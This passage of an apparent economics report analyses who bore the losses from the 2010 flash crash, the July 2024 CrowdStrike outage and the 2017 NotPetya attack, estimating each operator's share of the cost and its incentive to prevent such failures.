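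Capital matters less if the exchange or a court cancels the trades, because that erases both the firm's loss and the other side's gain. Cancelling Cassia's trades would have removed more than three-quarters of HanMag's loss. But traders often offset one position with another, and cancelling only one of the two can leave an innocent firm with a loss. Relying on winners to return the money voluntarily worked poorly in Korea because one firm held most of the gains.

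When erroneous trades are not cancelled, a fund and a court divide the loss differently. The Korean fund paid within a day, which protected everyone who had traded with HanMag, but it charged brokers who had done nothing wrong. The Japanese courts took almost nine years and made the exchange pay only for the part of the loss it could easily have prevented.

None of these arrangements left the firm at fault with a weak incentive overall. Most of each trading loss was a transfer, so the net loss to society was far smaller, and the incentive ratio was probably above 1 in all four cases. This is least certain for HanMag. Its owners lost about ₩20bn, while society lost the cost of nine years of litigation and any business that did not move to rivals. Once the owners had lost that ₩20bn, though, they had nothing more to lose, however long the program kept trading.

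## The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main US share indexes fell by more than 5% in about five minutes and then rebounded almost as fast. Knight's loss and HanMag's each had an obvious culprit, but the flash crash has at least three candidates: a mutual fund company that sold $4.1bn of futures, a London trader who placed fake orders, and the many trading firms whose programs stopped buying. The operator's share of the loss depends on which of them we treat as the operator, but most of the loss probably fell on other investors whichever we choose.

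### How a large sale ran out of buyers

The staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, published a joint report in September 2010. They traced the crash to the sale of 75,000 E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The seller wanted to hedge a large portfolio of shares against a fall in their prices. The staffs did not name the seller, but the press widely reported that it was Waddell & Reed, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a trade-press summary of the report.

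The market was weak before the sale began. Investors feared that a European government would default, and standing orders to buy E-minis had shrunk from $6bn in the morning to $2.65bn. At 2:32 p.m. the company started an algorithm set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or speed. The sale took about 20 minutes. Within the past year, the company had made a sale at least as large, but had done it partly by hand and spread it over five hours.

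The 9% rule relied on heavy trading being a sign of plentiful buyers. But much of the trading came from high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within moments and rarely hold many contracts. They first accumulated about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 between 2:41 and 2:44, competing with the algorithm for buyers. They also traded heavily among themselves, which raised the volume and made the algorithm sell faster. At the day's average volume, selling 75,000 contracts at 9% of each minute's volume would have taken about an hour.

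In the worst 15 seconds, high-frequency traders accounted for about half of all E-mini trading but bought only about 200 more contracts than they sold. The price fell another 1.7%, and buy orders shrank to $58m, about 1% of the morning's level. At 2:45:28 the futures exchange's system automatically paused trading for five seconds. Buyers returned and the price began to recover, while the algorithm kept selling until 2:51.

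By then the fall had spread to individual shares, because traders who profit from price gaps between markets had bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares. Many firms' trading programs shut off automatically when prices moved too far, and staff had to decide whether to resume trading. Some suspected faulty data, and others feared a disaster they had not yet heard about. With few real buyers left, some sales went through against "stub quotes", offers at absurd prices such as a penny. Market makers posted these to meet a duty to quote prices and never expected anyone to trade on them.

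The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) reports that about 86% of securities had lows for the day within 10% of their 2:40 p.m. price. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08 p.m. The Dow Jones index, which had been down nearly 1,000 points, closed 348 points lower, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

### The dispute over the cause

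CME Group (2010), which runs the E-mini futures market, denied that its customer had done anything wrong. It said the orders were legitimate hedging for a $75bn portfolio and made up only 1.3% of the day's volume. They made up less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, and more than half of the 75,000 contracts were sold while the market was already rising.

The exchange earns fees from such customers, and its volume figures understate the seller's role because so much of the volume was high-frequency traders trading contracts back and forth. Net sales are a better measure. According to the staff figures that FOW reports, investors who were mainly selling sold about 80,000 contracts net from 2:32 to 2:45, and the algorithm accounted for about 35,000 of these. Investors who were mainly buying bought about 50,000. Without the algorithm, the other sellers would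 have sold only about 45,000, fewer than those investors bought. The comparison is rough because the falling price must have attracted some of the buyers and frightened some of the sellers into selling.

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, uses records of every account's E-mini trades that day and on the three days before. The high-frequency traders and market makers it studied never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, less than a tenth of the 75,000 in the planned sale, so a seller in a hurry had to find other buyers at lower prices. The high-frequency traders responded to price changes in much the same way during the crash as before it, so they probably did not cause it by suddenly changing their behaviour.

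This supports the staff report but doesn't independently confirm it, because the regulators based part of their account on an early version of the same study. Kirilenko and colleagues also mention that Nanex, a market data firm, disagreed and argued that the seller never sent orders designed to trade immediately. If so, the algorithm's orders would have waited for buyers and done less to push the price down. But another study they cite found that half of the algorithm's orders were market orders, which trade immediately at the best available price.

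In 2015, prosecutors named another suspect, Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in suburban London. He used spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel. His program placed four to six very large sell orders slightly above the market price and moved them whenever the price moved, so they almost never traded. Other traders mistook the orders for heavy selling and lowered their prices, which let Sarao buy cheaply. He admitted this in the *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 2016). Two days before the crash, he had the fifth-highest trading volume in the E-mini market and made $876,823.

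Fortune (2016) reported that prosecutors said Sarao had contributed to the instability behind the crash. His contribution was probably small. According to the court order, he switched on this program 3,653 times over about five years, and the price fell by a little more than one tick on average while it ran. A tick is the smallest possible price change, about 0.025% at the time, so the 5% fall on 6 May was around 200 ticks. His orders may have had more effect in a market that was already short of buyers, but they can hardly have been the main cause.

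The large sale is the most likely trigger, and the shortage of buyers explains why it did so much damage. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, concluded that there was "no one culprit" (Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*).

### Who was the operator?

The mutual fund company fits the definition best. It ran the algorithm, did not intend the crash, and could have prevented much of the harm by setting a minimum price or selling over several hours. The sale can be a software control failure even if the exchange is right that it was legitimate, because such a failure does not require anyone to break a rule.

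Sarao is harder to count as an operator. He meant to move prices, though presumably not to cause a crash, and stopping his program might not have prevented one. The trading firms that withdrew are even harder to count as operators. Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC at the time, described their withdrawals as rational for each firm but extremely disruptive in aggregate (*Remarks Before the Investment Company Institute's General Membership Meeting*, 2011). No single firm could have prevented the crash by staying in the market, and a firm that tried would have risked large losses.

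The mutual fund company combines a fund, whose investors own its shares and futures, with a management company that runs the fund for a fee. If we count the fund as the operator, its investors are owners and their losses are the operator's own. If we instead count the management company, which lost almost nothing itself, the investors are its contract partners.

### The 60% line between losers and those made whole

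After the market closed, officials from the stock exchanges agreed to cancel any trade made between 2:40 and 3:00 at a price at least 60% away from the last price at or before 2:40. The SEC at first counted 286 affected securities, about 70% of them exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares or bonds and trade like a single share. *Strengthening Our Equity Market Structure* (Schapiro, 2010) puts the final tally at more than 20,000 trades in 324 securities.

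Cancelling a trade gave the seller back the shares and the buyer back the money. Suppose a share traded at $40 before the crash, fell below $16 and soon recovered. An investor who sold 100 shares at $15.90 got them back and lost nothing. If an investor sold 100 at $16.10, the trade stood, because that price was only 59.75% below $40, short of the 60% threshold for cancellation. Once the price recovered, that investor was $2,390 worse off and the buyer kept the gain.

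The exchanges needed a cutoff for cancelling trades, since cancelling every trade at a poor price would have hurt buyers who had taken a real risk, but they chose it after the crash. Traders complained that the process was opaque, according to FOW, and some said that the fear of cancellations had affected their decisions during the crash. A firm that had already resold its shares could lose money if an exchange cancelled only the purchase, so the possibility of cancellations gave buyers another reason not to buy.

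### How stop-loss orders hurt individual investors

Many individual investors limit their losses with stop-loss orders, which tell a broker to sell a share if its price falls to a chosen level. The most common kind then sells at whatever price is available. An investor with a $40 share and a stop at $36 expects to receive about $36, but gets $20 if the only buyers left are offering $20. On 6 May that sale would have stood, because $20 is only 50% below $40. Stop-loss orders can also trigger one another, as each forced sale pushes the price down towards the next investor's stop.

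Schapiro said in September 2010 that the crash had triggered an estimated $2bn or more of individual investors' stop-loss orders within half an hour. She gave a "hypothetical illustration" in which these investors would have lost more than $200m if each order had gone through at 10% below the day's closing price. Nobody seems to have published a measured total for these losses.

The 10% discount looks rather high, though she called it very conservative. Over 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 sold within 10% of their 2:40 price. About 2bn shares worth $56bn traded in that time, so the remaining 2% were worth roughly $1.1bn at the average price. Even if all those shares came from stop-loss orders, almost half of the $2bn must have sold at smaller discounts. The worst trades could still have pulled the average above 10%, but the exchanges cancelled the most extreme ones. An average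 loss of 5% would put the total at about $100m, so a range of $100m to $200m seems reasonable.

### Who gained, and whether investors left

Newspapers often describe the crash by the value it temporarily erased. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) refers to a "$1-trillion sell-off". Investors who held their shares recovered nearly all of that value within minutes. The lasting losses fell on people who sold while prices were down, and most of what they lost went to the buyers.

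Short-term traders were among those who profited. Schapiro said high-frequency traders had a "very profitable" day, and that they were net sellers of shares as the market fell. According to The London Economic, Sarao made nearly a million dollars that day. Ordinary investors who bought near the bottom also gained, unless the exchanges cancelled their trades.

If the crash drove people out of the stock market for good, the cost to society could be much larger than any of these transfers, because companies would find it harder to raise money. Schapiro said in a speech four months later that equity mutual funds had seen net withdrawals every week since the crash. Retail brokers also told the SEC that their customers had pulled back. She acknowledged that there could be other reasons, and an obvious one is the European debt crisis, which had unsettled the market on 6 May. Without an estimate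 of what investors would otherwise have done, the withdrawals are weak evidence of the crash's effect.

### What the seller and Sarao paid

The seller's main cost was the poor price it got for its futures. It sold nearly half of them as the market fell and the rest during the recovery. If its average price was 2.5% below the level before the crash, or half of the 5% fall, it lost about $100m on the $4.1bn sale. It seems to have paid no regulatory fines or compensation.

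That $100m would have been about 0.13% of the $75bn portfolio, and it presumably fell on the funds' investors. A manager that charged 1% a year would have lost about $1m in annual fees. The people who chose the algorithm's settings therefore had much less at stake than the investors.

Hedgeweek's *US Federal Court orders Sarao to pay over USD38m for price manipulation* reports that the court ordered Sarao to give up $12.9m of profits and pay a $25.7m penalty. He also spent four months in jail and was sentenced to a year's home detention. The $38.6m total covered about five years of trading, not just the day of the crash, and was based on his gains rather than on others' losses. His profits were to go to the US government, according to Fortune. Investors who lost money in the crash seem to have received none of the $38.6m.

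Sarao had to repay his profits plus a penalty of twice that amount, so he owed three times what he had made. Ignoring the risk of jail, a spoofer facing the same terms would still expect to profit if the chance of being caught was below one in three. The authorities took almost five years after the crash to charge him.

### Estimating the share that fell on others

These estimates count the fund as the operator and assume that its sale caused the whole crash.

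| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund's loss on its own sale | $123m | $103m | $41m |
| Individuals' stop-loss orders | $100m | $150m | $200m |
| Other investors who sold shares | $0 | $520m | $780m |
| Share that fell on others | 45% | 87% | 96% |
| Operator's share | 55% | 13% | 4% |

The fund's loss assumes average discounts of 3%, 2.5% and 1% in the low, middle and high cases. The low case counts only the stop-loss orders, at a 5% discount, so it surely understates what others lost. The middle and high cases estimate other investors' losses from the $56bn of shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00. High-frequency traders made up more than half of the market's volume, so other investors sold at most about $28bn, including the $2bn of stop-loss orders. The remaining $26bn is multiplied by a guessed discount of 2% or 3%. Investors who sold futures during the fall also lost money,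 and including their losses would raise the share that fell on others.

The choice of operator matters as much as these guesses. Others bore about 99% or more of the loss if the management company is treated as the operator, and all of it if Sarao is, because he made a profit and compensated nobody. In either case, nearly all the losers were outsiders. The exceptions were the fund's own investors, who had contracts with the management company.

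The contrast with Knight comes mainly from who was trading at the distorted prices. Knight itself lost on most of the bad trades its router caused. In the flash crash, the fund sold $4.1bn of futures, while others traded $56bn of shares during the worst 20 minutes.

The fund may still have had a strong enough incentive to avoid the crash. Most of the losses were transfers, so the net loss may have been below $100m, in which case the fund's incentive ratio was above 1. But a lasting fall in confidence could easily have pushed the net loss far above that. The management company's ratio was much lower on any assumption. If the crash cost the company $1m, its ratio was below 1 unless the crash cost society less than $1m.

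## The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 and who has paid for it

When a trading program fails, its operator usually loses money on the bad orders. But the computers that CrowdStrike's security software crashed on 19 July 2024 belonged to the company's customers, who bore most of the loss. Two years later CrowdStrike had borne perhaps 3% to 6% of the total, and a lawsuit by Delta Air Lines could still raise that to between 8% and 15%.

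### How one file crashed 8.5 million computers

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, installs a small program called a sensor on each of a customer's computers to monitor for attacks. The sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. It can monitor almost everything from there, but an error in the kernel stops the whole computer. CrowdStrike often sends the sensors small configuration files to help them detect new kinds of attack. Customers could postpone new versions of the sensor itself, but CrowdStrike sent these files to everyone at once.

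On 19 July CrowdStrike sent Windows computers a file that called for 21 pieces of data when the company's sensor software supplied only 20. The sensor tried to read the missing item from memory beyond the end of its list, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes later. By then many computers were crashing every time they restarted, and staff had to go from machine to machine deleting the file by hand. Microsoft put the number of affected devices at 8.5m, according to View from the Wing's *CrowdStrike Stranded Passengers*.

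CrowdStrike is the operator here, the businesses that licensed Falcon are its contract partners, and their passengers and patients are outsiders.

### What the $5.4bn estimate covers

The best-known estimate of customers' losses is in Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024), a press release from a firm that monitors cloud services and arranges insurance against their failure. It puts the direct loss to Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4bn. Health care companies lost $1.94bn, banks $1.15bn and the six airlines $860m. Manufacturers, the largest sector by revenue, lost only $36m. Parametrix counted 125 affected companies, so the average loss was about $43m.

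Parametrix modelled the $5.4bn figure from its live monitoring of 6,000 technology businesses, its records of past cloud failures and its experience of what interruptions cost. It published the estimate five days after the outage, before most companies could have added up their losses. Parametrix also sells insurance against this kind of event, which gives it some interest in a large number.

Two airlines later reported losses that provide a check on the $860m airline figure. Delta reported a loss of $500m and United a loss of $114m, which leaves about $246m for the other four airlines, or roughly $60m each. That split is plausible because Delta took much longer to recover than its rivals. No similar check exists for health care, the largest item.

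The estimate covers only Fortune 500 companies, so it leaves out smaller American firms, most non-profit hospitals, every company based abroad, public bodies and the public. CrowdStrike earns about 32% of its revenue outside the US. If losses were proportional to CrowdStrike's revenue, and the Fortune 500 had borne all US losses, customers abroad would have lost another $2.5bn. Adding a guess of $2bn for smaller American customers brings the total for contract partners to about $10bn.

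But even the $5.4bn may be too high as a measure of net loss, because some of the missed sales went to rivals or happened a few days later.

### How much insurance covered

Parametrix expected insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of the $5.4bn, or between $540m and $1.08bn. Large companies usually agree to bear the first part of any loss themselves, and many had bought policies whose limits were low compared with what an outage could cost.

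United did much better. It put its covered loss at $113.7m and had agreed to absorb the first $50m, according to Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026). Seven insurers paid, but Homesite refused to pay $5m. If the seven paid the rest of the claim, United recovered about $59m, or just over half of its covered loss.

United and Homesite sued each other in July 2026, and their dispute shows that even one company's loss can be uncertain. United's claim includes $20.4m of meals, hotels, cash and travel credits for stranded passengers, which it says US regulations required. Homesite says that United itself called some of these payments "gestures of goodwill" (Romero, 2026, *Homesite asks court to rule United's CrowdStrike claim isn't covered*). Homesite's layer of cover appears to start once losses pass $95m. Without the $20.4m, United's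 loss would be $93.2m and Homesite would owe nothing.

Homesite also alleges that United had already recovered some of its losses from unnamed third parties. CrowdStrike may be one of them, since it has told investors that it offered settlements to some customers.

These payouts do not change CrowdStrike's share, which is calculated from losses before insurance, but insurers had to pay many claims from one event at once.

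### What the outage cost CrowdStrike

CrowdStrike lists the direct costs of the outage separately in its quarterly results. They came to $60.1m in the year to January 2025, $117.7m in the following year and $18.1m in the three months to April 2026, for a total of $195.9m. In the next quarter the company recorded a recovery of $14.5m, which reduced the total to $181.4m.

More than four-fifths of the $181.4m appears under general and administrative expenses, which include lawyers' and other professional fees. Only about $9m appears under research and development, which presumably includes the cost of fixing the software and the way it is tested. Engineers' ordinary salaries are probably not in these figures, so the true cost of the repairs was higher. But CrowdStrike seems to have spent far more on defending itself than on fixing the fault.

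The figures are also net of insurance. If the $14.5m recovery came from insurers, $196m is the better figure for calculating the operator's share, though it is still too low by the amount insurers paid earlier.

CrowdStrike also gave its customers concessions, which it called customer commitment packages. According to its annual report for the year to January 2026, these included discounts, extra products, professional services, flexible payment terms and longer subscriptions. MarketBeat (2024) put the expected loss of recurring revenue from the packages and slower sales at about $60m. The packages then cost about $11m of revenue in the three months to April 2025, and the company expected to lose another $10m to $15m in each of the next three quarters, according to Briefing.com's *Story Stocks®*. Together these come to between $100m and $116m. Part of the effect was to push revenue into later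 periods, so some of this may be delayed rather than lost.

Lost sales are the hardest cost to measure. CrowdStrike says it can't reasonably quantify the outage's precise impact, but its results give a rough idea. In the three months to October 2024, the first full quarter after the outage, annual recurring revenue grew by $153m, compared with $218m in the quarter before. If it took a year to make up the $65m difference, CrowdStrike lost about $65m of revenue. This estimate partly double counts the $60m, because the discounts and slower sales behind that figure also held down recurring revenue.

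CrowdStrike lost few customers. Its gross retention, the share of recurring revenue a company keeps before counting any new sales, fell by less than half a percentage point and remained over 97%, according to an earnings call published by AlphaStreet. Two years later, recurring revenue grew by $419m in a single quarter, which the chief executive called the best in the company's history, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *CrowdStrike's Record Q3 Overshadowed by $43.9B Zscaler Deal* (2026).

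CrowdStrike's own losses come to about $260m, with $196m in direct costs and $65m in lost sales. Another $100m or so went to customers as concessions. The total of about $360m is roughly 9% of the company's revenue in the year of the outage.

### Stranded passengers and disrupted hospitals

Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights, affecting 1.3m passengers. United cancelled more than 1,600, stranding over 200,000. Passengers who sued CrowdStrike said they had paid for replacement flights, hotel rooms, toiletries and medication, and had missed work. One plaintiff, Julio del Rio, sought the cost of new flights and Uber rides after disruptions in Hawaii and California, according to the court order published by Courthouse News (2026).

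Nobody seems to have added up what passengers lost. United's $20.4m of compensation comes to about $100 per stranded passenger. If the average passenger on the two airlines lost another $300 in unreimbursed time and expenses, the total would be about $450m. Passengers on other airlines, especially outside the US, would add to this.

Hospital patients may have suffered more serious harm, but there is even less evidence about it. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) measured whether hospitals' internet-based services were working and found disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals with available data, or 34%. Of the nearly 1,100 services it examined, 239 had a direct role in patient care.

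Most of the disruptions were short. According to a correction to the study, *Errors in Results* (2025), hospitals restored 58% of about 550 services within six hours, while 8% were down for more than 48 hours.

The study shows that the outage widely disrupted health care, but it doesn't show how many patients were harmed. Hospitals can often use paper records for a few hours with little effect on treatment, but even a short failure could be dangerous at the wrong moment. The researchers identified disruptions by their timing, so some may have had other causes. Without data on delayed operations or deaths, any dollar figure for patients would be a guess. The estimate below uses $1bn for all outsiders, about half of it for Delta's and United's passengers. That total could easily be wrong by a factor of three in either direction.

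### The liability cap and Delta's lawsuit

Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court in October 2024. It says the outage cost it $550m in lost revenue and extra expenses but saved it $50m on fuel, for a net loss of $500m (2LT). CrowdStrike's lawyer, Michael Carlinsky, replied that any damages would be "contractually capped in the single-digit-millions of dollars" (Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*).

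A liability cap is a contract term that limits what one party can owe the other. Software vendors often set it at the fees the customer has paid, perhaps over the previous year. With a cap of $5m, Delta would bear 99% of its $500m loss. The cap also reduces the vendor's incentive to take care, because CrowdStrike would owe nothing more under the contract for a customer's losses beyond $5m.

Such caps make sense because a vendor that had to repay every customer in full could go bankrupt over a single bad file, or would have to charge far more for its software. CrowdStrike had $4.0bn of cash at the end of July 2024, less than the Fortune 500's estimated losses from the outage. Customers also know much better than the vendor how much they depend on each computer, and they can keep backups or buy insurance. But CrowdStrike's customers could not inspect or delay the file, so they could not prevent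 the crash.

Delta's case therefore depends on avoiding the cap. Courts often refuse to enforce a cap that protects a grossly negligent party, meaning one that failed to take even slight care. The Tokyo Stock Exchange's contract with Mizuho had a similar exception, which cost the exchange ¥10.7bn.

On 16 May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let Delta try to prove gross negligence, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). She cited Delta's allegation that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tried the file on one computer before releasing it. She also allowed a claim of computer trespass, which means using or altering someone's computer without authority. Delta argues that it never authorised an update of this kind. If so, its claim rests on a duty outside the contract, which helps it avoid the usual limits on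 suing for purely financial loss.

Transportation Today reports that the judge threw out Delta's claims of intentional misrepresentation and fraud by omission. The judge found that Delta's allegations, if true, could support its remaining claims, but did not decide whether CrowdStrike was grossly negligent or whether the cap applies. CrowdStrike said in its report for the three months to April 2026 that the two sides were still gathering evidence from each other and that it could not estimate its possible loss.

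Other customers appear to have received little. CrowdStrike described its settlement offers as immaterial and said that insurance would cover all of them. Even if the offers totaled $50m, they would raise CrowdStrike's share of the losses by less than one percentage point.

### How much of Delta's loss was its own fault

CrowdStrike admits that its update started the problem but says Delta's own response prolonged it. Delta's disruption lasted five days, while United was fully back online by the morning of the fourth day. Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, said Delta depended more on Windows than other airlines did and that CrowdStrike had offered only free consulting advice. CrowdStrike said its chief executive had personally contacted Bastian to offer help but got no response (Fortune (2024)). The US Department of Transportation investigated why Delta took so long to recover, and iTnews'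 *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown* reports that the investigation has ended.

Delta lost $500m over 7,000 cancelled flights, and United lost $113.7m over 1,600. Both figures come to about $71,000 a flight, so Delta's claim doesn't look inflated for the number of flights it cancelled. If Delta had cancelled only 1,600 flights at the same cost, it would have lost about $114m. This suggests that its slow recovery cost it the other $386m.

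This $386m is probably the most one could blame on Delta. Delta and United had different schedules and systems, and heavy use of Windows is not careless in itself. If Bastian is right about Delta's heavy use of Windows, even a well-run recovery might have taken longer than United's.

If the court finds Delta partly at fault, it could reduce the damages, as the Tokyo court did when it cut Mizuho's award by 30%. The same reduction would leave Delta with $350m. If the court blamed Delta for the whole $386m, CrowdStrike would owe at most $114m. It might owe nothing for negligence, because Georgia law generally bars a claim by anyone who is at least half responsible for their own loss.

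Delta could be counted as a second operator for the later days of the disruption, because it ran the systems that stayed down and could have restored them sooner. A payment from CrowdStrike to Delta would then only move money between two operators, which would together bear about 15% of the Fortune 500's losses whoever wins the lawsuit. Delta's passengers had no agreement with CrowdStrike, but they had bought tickets from Delta, so they would then count as customers of an operator.

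### Why passengers and investors got nothing from CrowdStrike

Passengers who say Delta wrongly refused them full refunds have won the right to pursue a class action against the airline, but passengers who sued CrowdStrike for negligence and public nuisance have lost twice.

A federal court in Texas dismissed the air travelers' class action in June 2025 without deciding whether CrowdStrike had been careless. It held that the Airline Deregulation Act blocked the claims (Bloomberg Tax's *CrowdStrike Defeats Air Traveler Class Action Over Mass Outage* (2025)). This 1978 law overrides state laws related to an airline's prices, routes or services. The court applied it to claims against a software company because they concerned delayed and cancelled flights, which are airline services. It also reasoned that making vendors liable could change what airlines pay for security software, and so affect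 fares and services.

The second argument is economically weak, even if it is legally sound. If security software becomes more expensive because faulty updates strand passengers, airlines have a reason to choose vendors that test their updates properly.

The Fifth Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court for Texas, upheld the dismissal on 20 May without giving reasons. In June the passengers asked all of the court's judges to rehear the case (Chiem, 2026, *Flyers Ask Full 5th Circ. To Rehear CrowdStrike IT Outage Suit*). Gary Leff, who writes View from the Wing, thinks CrowdStrike has the better legal argument but doubts that it makes sense to let Delta sue and not its passengers.

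CrowdStrike's investors did no better with their suit, which accused the company of making false or misleading statements. A judge dismissed it on 12 January 2026, and they did not appeal, according to CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies*. In March and April, courts also dismissed the remaining suits that shareholders had brought on the company's behalf against its officers and directors. The investors' defeat makes little difference to the operator's share of the cost, because a settlement would mostly have moved money from current shareholders to earlier ones, though it would have generated more legal fees.

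### Estimating CrowdStrike's share

The first column below counts only Parametrix's estimate for the Fortune 500. The second adds the guesses for other customers and for outsiders.

| | Fortune 500 only | All customers and outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike's own losses | $260m | $260m |
| Contract partners' losses | $5.4bn | $10bn |
| Outsiders' losses | not counted | $1bn |
| Concessions to customers | $100m | $100m |
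| Operator's share if the cap holds | 6% | 3% |
| Operator's share if Delta wins in full | 15% | 8% |
| Net loss | $2.9bn | $6.2bn |
| Incentive ratio if the cap holds | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Incentive ratio if Delta wins in full | 0.30 | 0.14 |

The concessions count as compensation. CrowdStrike pays Delta $5m if the cap holds and $500m if Delta wins in full, before any punitive damages. If the court reduced the award to $114m because Delta recovered slowly, CrowdStrike's share would be 8% in the first column and 4% in the second. The net loss assumes that half of the contract partners' losses were transfers to rivals or sales that the partners made later, and adds $200m for CrowdStrike's legal and response costs.

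The assumption about transfers is the weakest part of the table, but the incentive ratio stays below 1 even if that assumption is badly wrong. With the cap in place and only the Fortune 500 counted, the ratio would reach 1 only if more than 95% of the customers' losses were transfers. That is hard to believe because so much of the damage was idle staff, grounded aircraft and technicians repairing computers by hand.

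A Delta victory could have a much larger effect than the table shows if other customers then used the same argument. If every contract partner recovered its losses in full, CrowdStrike would bear about 91% of the total in the second column. But the cash it had in 2024 would not have covered $10bn. Settlements already signed and time limits on claims would also stop many customers from following Delta.

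The share price could be a stronger incentive. CrowdStrike had about 244m shares at the time, so a lasting fall of about $25 a share would have cost shareholders as much as the whole net loss in the second column. The price fell by more than that on the first day of trading after the outage, but it was back above its earlier level within a year. Shareholders who sold in between lost money, mostly to the people who bought from them. Executives deciding how carefully to test an update can't know that the price will recover, so fear of a collapse may make them more careful than the eventual cost would.

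Even a weak incentive should have been enough to prevent this failure. If testing a file on one computer costs $1,000, testing every update would pay for itself if it prevented one such outage in about 365,000 updates. CrowdStrike, like Knight with its unchecked installation, more likely overlooked the danger than decided the test was not worth the money.

The low ratio matters more for expensive safeguards. A vendor can release each file to a small group of computers and wait before sending it to the rest, but this leaves the rest unprotected against new attacks for longer. At a ratio of 0.06, a vendor that considered only its own losses would reject such a safeguard unless each dollar it cost prevented at least $17 of net loss. CrowdStrike did start releasing these files in stages after the outage, so it probably considers more than its own past losses. Customers who had just spent days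 repairing computers had good reason to demand the change.

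## NotPetya in 2017 and the losses of its victims' customers

CrowdStrike's customers passed some of their losses on to passengers and patients, but nobody has measured how much. Economists have estimated such losses for NotPetya, malware that Russian military intelligence released against Ukraine on 27 June 2017. It also disabled large companies elsewhere, and their customers lost money when deliveries stopped. Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020) estimated in *Pirates without Borders* that these customers lost about four times as much as the companies did. If so, the companies bore about 20% of the combined loss. The estimate is much less certain than it looks.

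### Why a deliberate attack belongs here

The attackers got in through M.E.Doc, a tax program made by the Ukrainian firm Intellect Service. About 80% of Ukrainian businesses used it, according to *NotPetya*, a Columbia University case study (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021). The attackers reportedly stole an employee's password, exploited a server that nobody had updated in four years, and put a backdoor in the program's updates.

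Once inside a company, NotPetya spread from computer to computer without human help. One of its tools exploited a flaw in Windows, and another collected passwords from a computer's memory. Microsoft had already released a patch for the flaw, but the malware could take passwords from an unpatched computer and use them to enter patched ones. It displayed a ransom demand, but the attackers could not unlock the files, even for victims who paid.

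The attackers meant to do harm in Ukraine, so only the damage elsewhere can be counted as a software control failure, and much of it probably was one. Crosignani and colleagues describe the wider spread as inadvertent, and the malware also reached two Russian state companies, Rosneft and Gazprom. Steinberg and colleagues think Russia also wanted to punish foreign companies for doing business in Ukraine, in which case some of the foreign damage was intentional. But the attackers are very unlikely to have been aiming at American truckers waiting for containers.

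The companies could also have done more to contain the malware. It entered the shipping line Maersk through one computer in Odessa, then spread worldwide because Maersk had not divided its network into separate parts. Some of Maersk's servers ran Windows 2000, which Microsoft no longer supported. Staff had planned and budgeted for a security redesign, but it did not count towards senior IT managers' bonuses, and they never carried it out.

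### How the study measured customers' losses

Crosignani and colleagues searched company filings and more than 4,500 newspaper articles for NotPetya's victims. They left out firms in Ukraine and Russia, and unlisted bodies such as hospitals and government agencies, which left eight large listed companies. In a database of almost a million supply relationships, they found 233 customers and 320 suppliers of those eight.

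They compared the change in each customer's profits with the change at firms in the same industry, country and size group that had no recorded link to the eight. In their example, two American makers of medical equipment are about the same size, but one ships with Maersk and the other with a line that NotPetya missed. If the first maker's profits fall relative to the second's after the attack, the difference is an estimate of what Maersk's stoppage cost the first maker.

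The full data covered 15,781 firms from 2014 to 2018. After the attack, the yearly profits of the victims' customers before interest and tax, measured as a share of assets, fell by 1.3 percentage points relative to similar firms. This is a large drop, since the median firm earned only about 5% of its assets a year. Two results suggest that the attack caused it. Profits in the two groups had followed similar paths before 2017, and the drop was larger among customers whose supplier had lost more relative to its size.

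From this drop, Crosignani and colleagues derived what they call a conservative estimate of $7.3bn for the customers' total loss. The eight companies reported these costs:

| Company | Business | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Merck | medicines and vaccines | $670m |
| FedEx | parcel delivery | $400m |
| Maersk | shipping | $300m |
| Mondelez | food | $180m |
| Reckitt Benckiser | consumer goods | $117m |
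| Nuance | dictation software for hospitals | $92m |
| Beiersdorf | skin care | $43m |
| WPP | advertising | $15m |
| Total | | $1,817m |

The combined loss is therefore about $9.1bn, of which the eight companies bore 20% and their customers 80%. If the companies count as the operators, their customers are contract partners.

Reimbursements do not distort this figure much. Maersk reimbursed some clients, reportedly including one with a seven-figure cheque. These payments added to Maersk's costs from the attack but also raised the clients' profits, so the study's method counts them once, as a loss to Maersk.

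If the fourfold multiple holds for Maersk, its customers lost $1.2bn, and a redesign that prevented Maersk's own $300m loss would have saved $1.5bn in total. Maersk had a reason to consider only its own loss, and its IT managers' bonuses gave them little reason to consider Maersk's loss or its customers' losses.

### Which customers lost money

The losses fell on customers that had few alternative suppliers. Profits as a share of assets fell by 2.9 percentage points among customers with one to four suppliers in the industry of the company hit by NotPetya, but did not fall among those with five or more. Customers also lost more when the supplier that was hit spent heavily on research, probably because its products were harder to replace.

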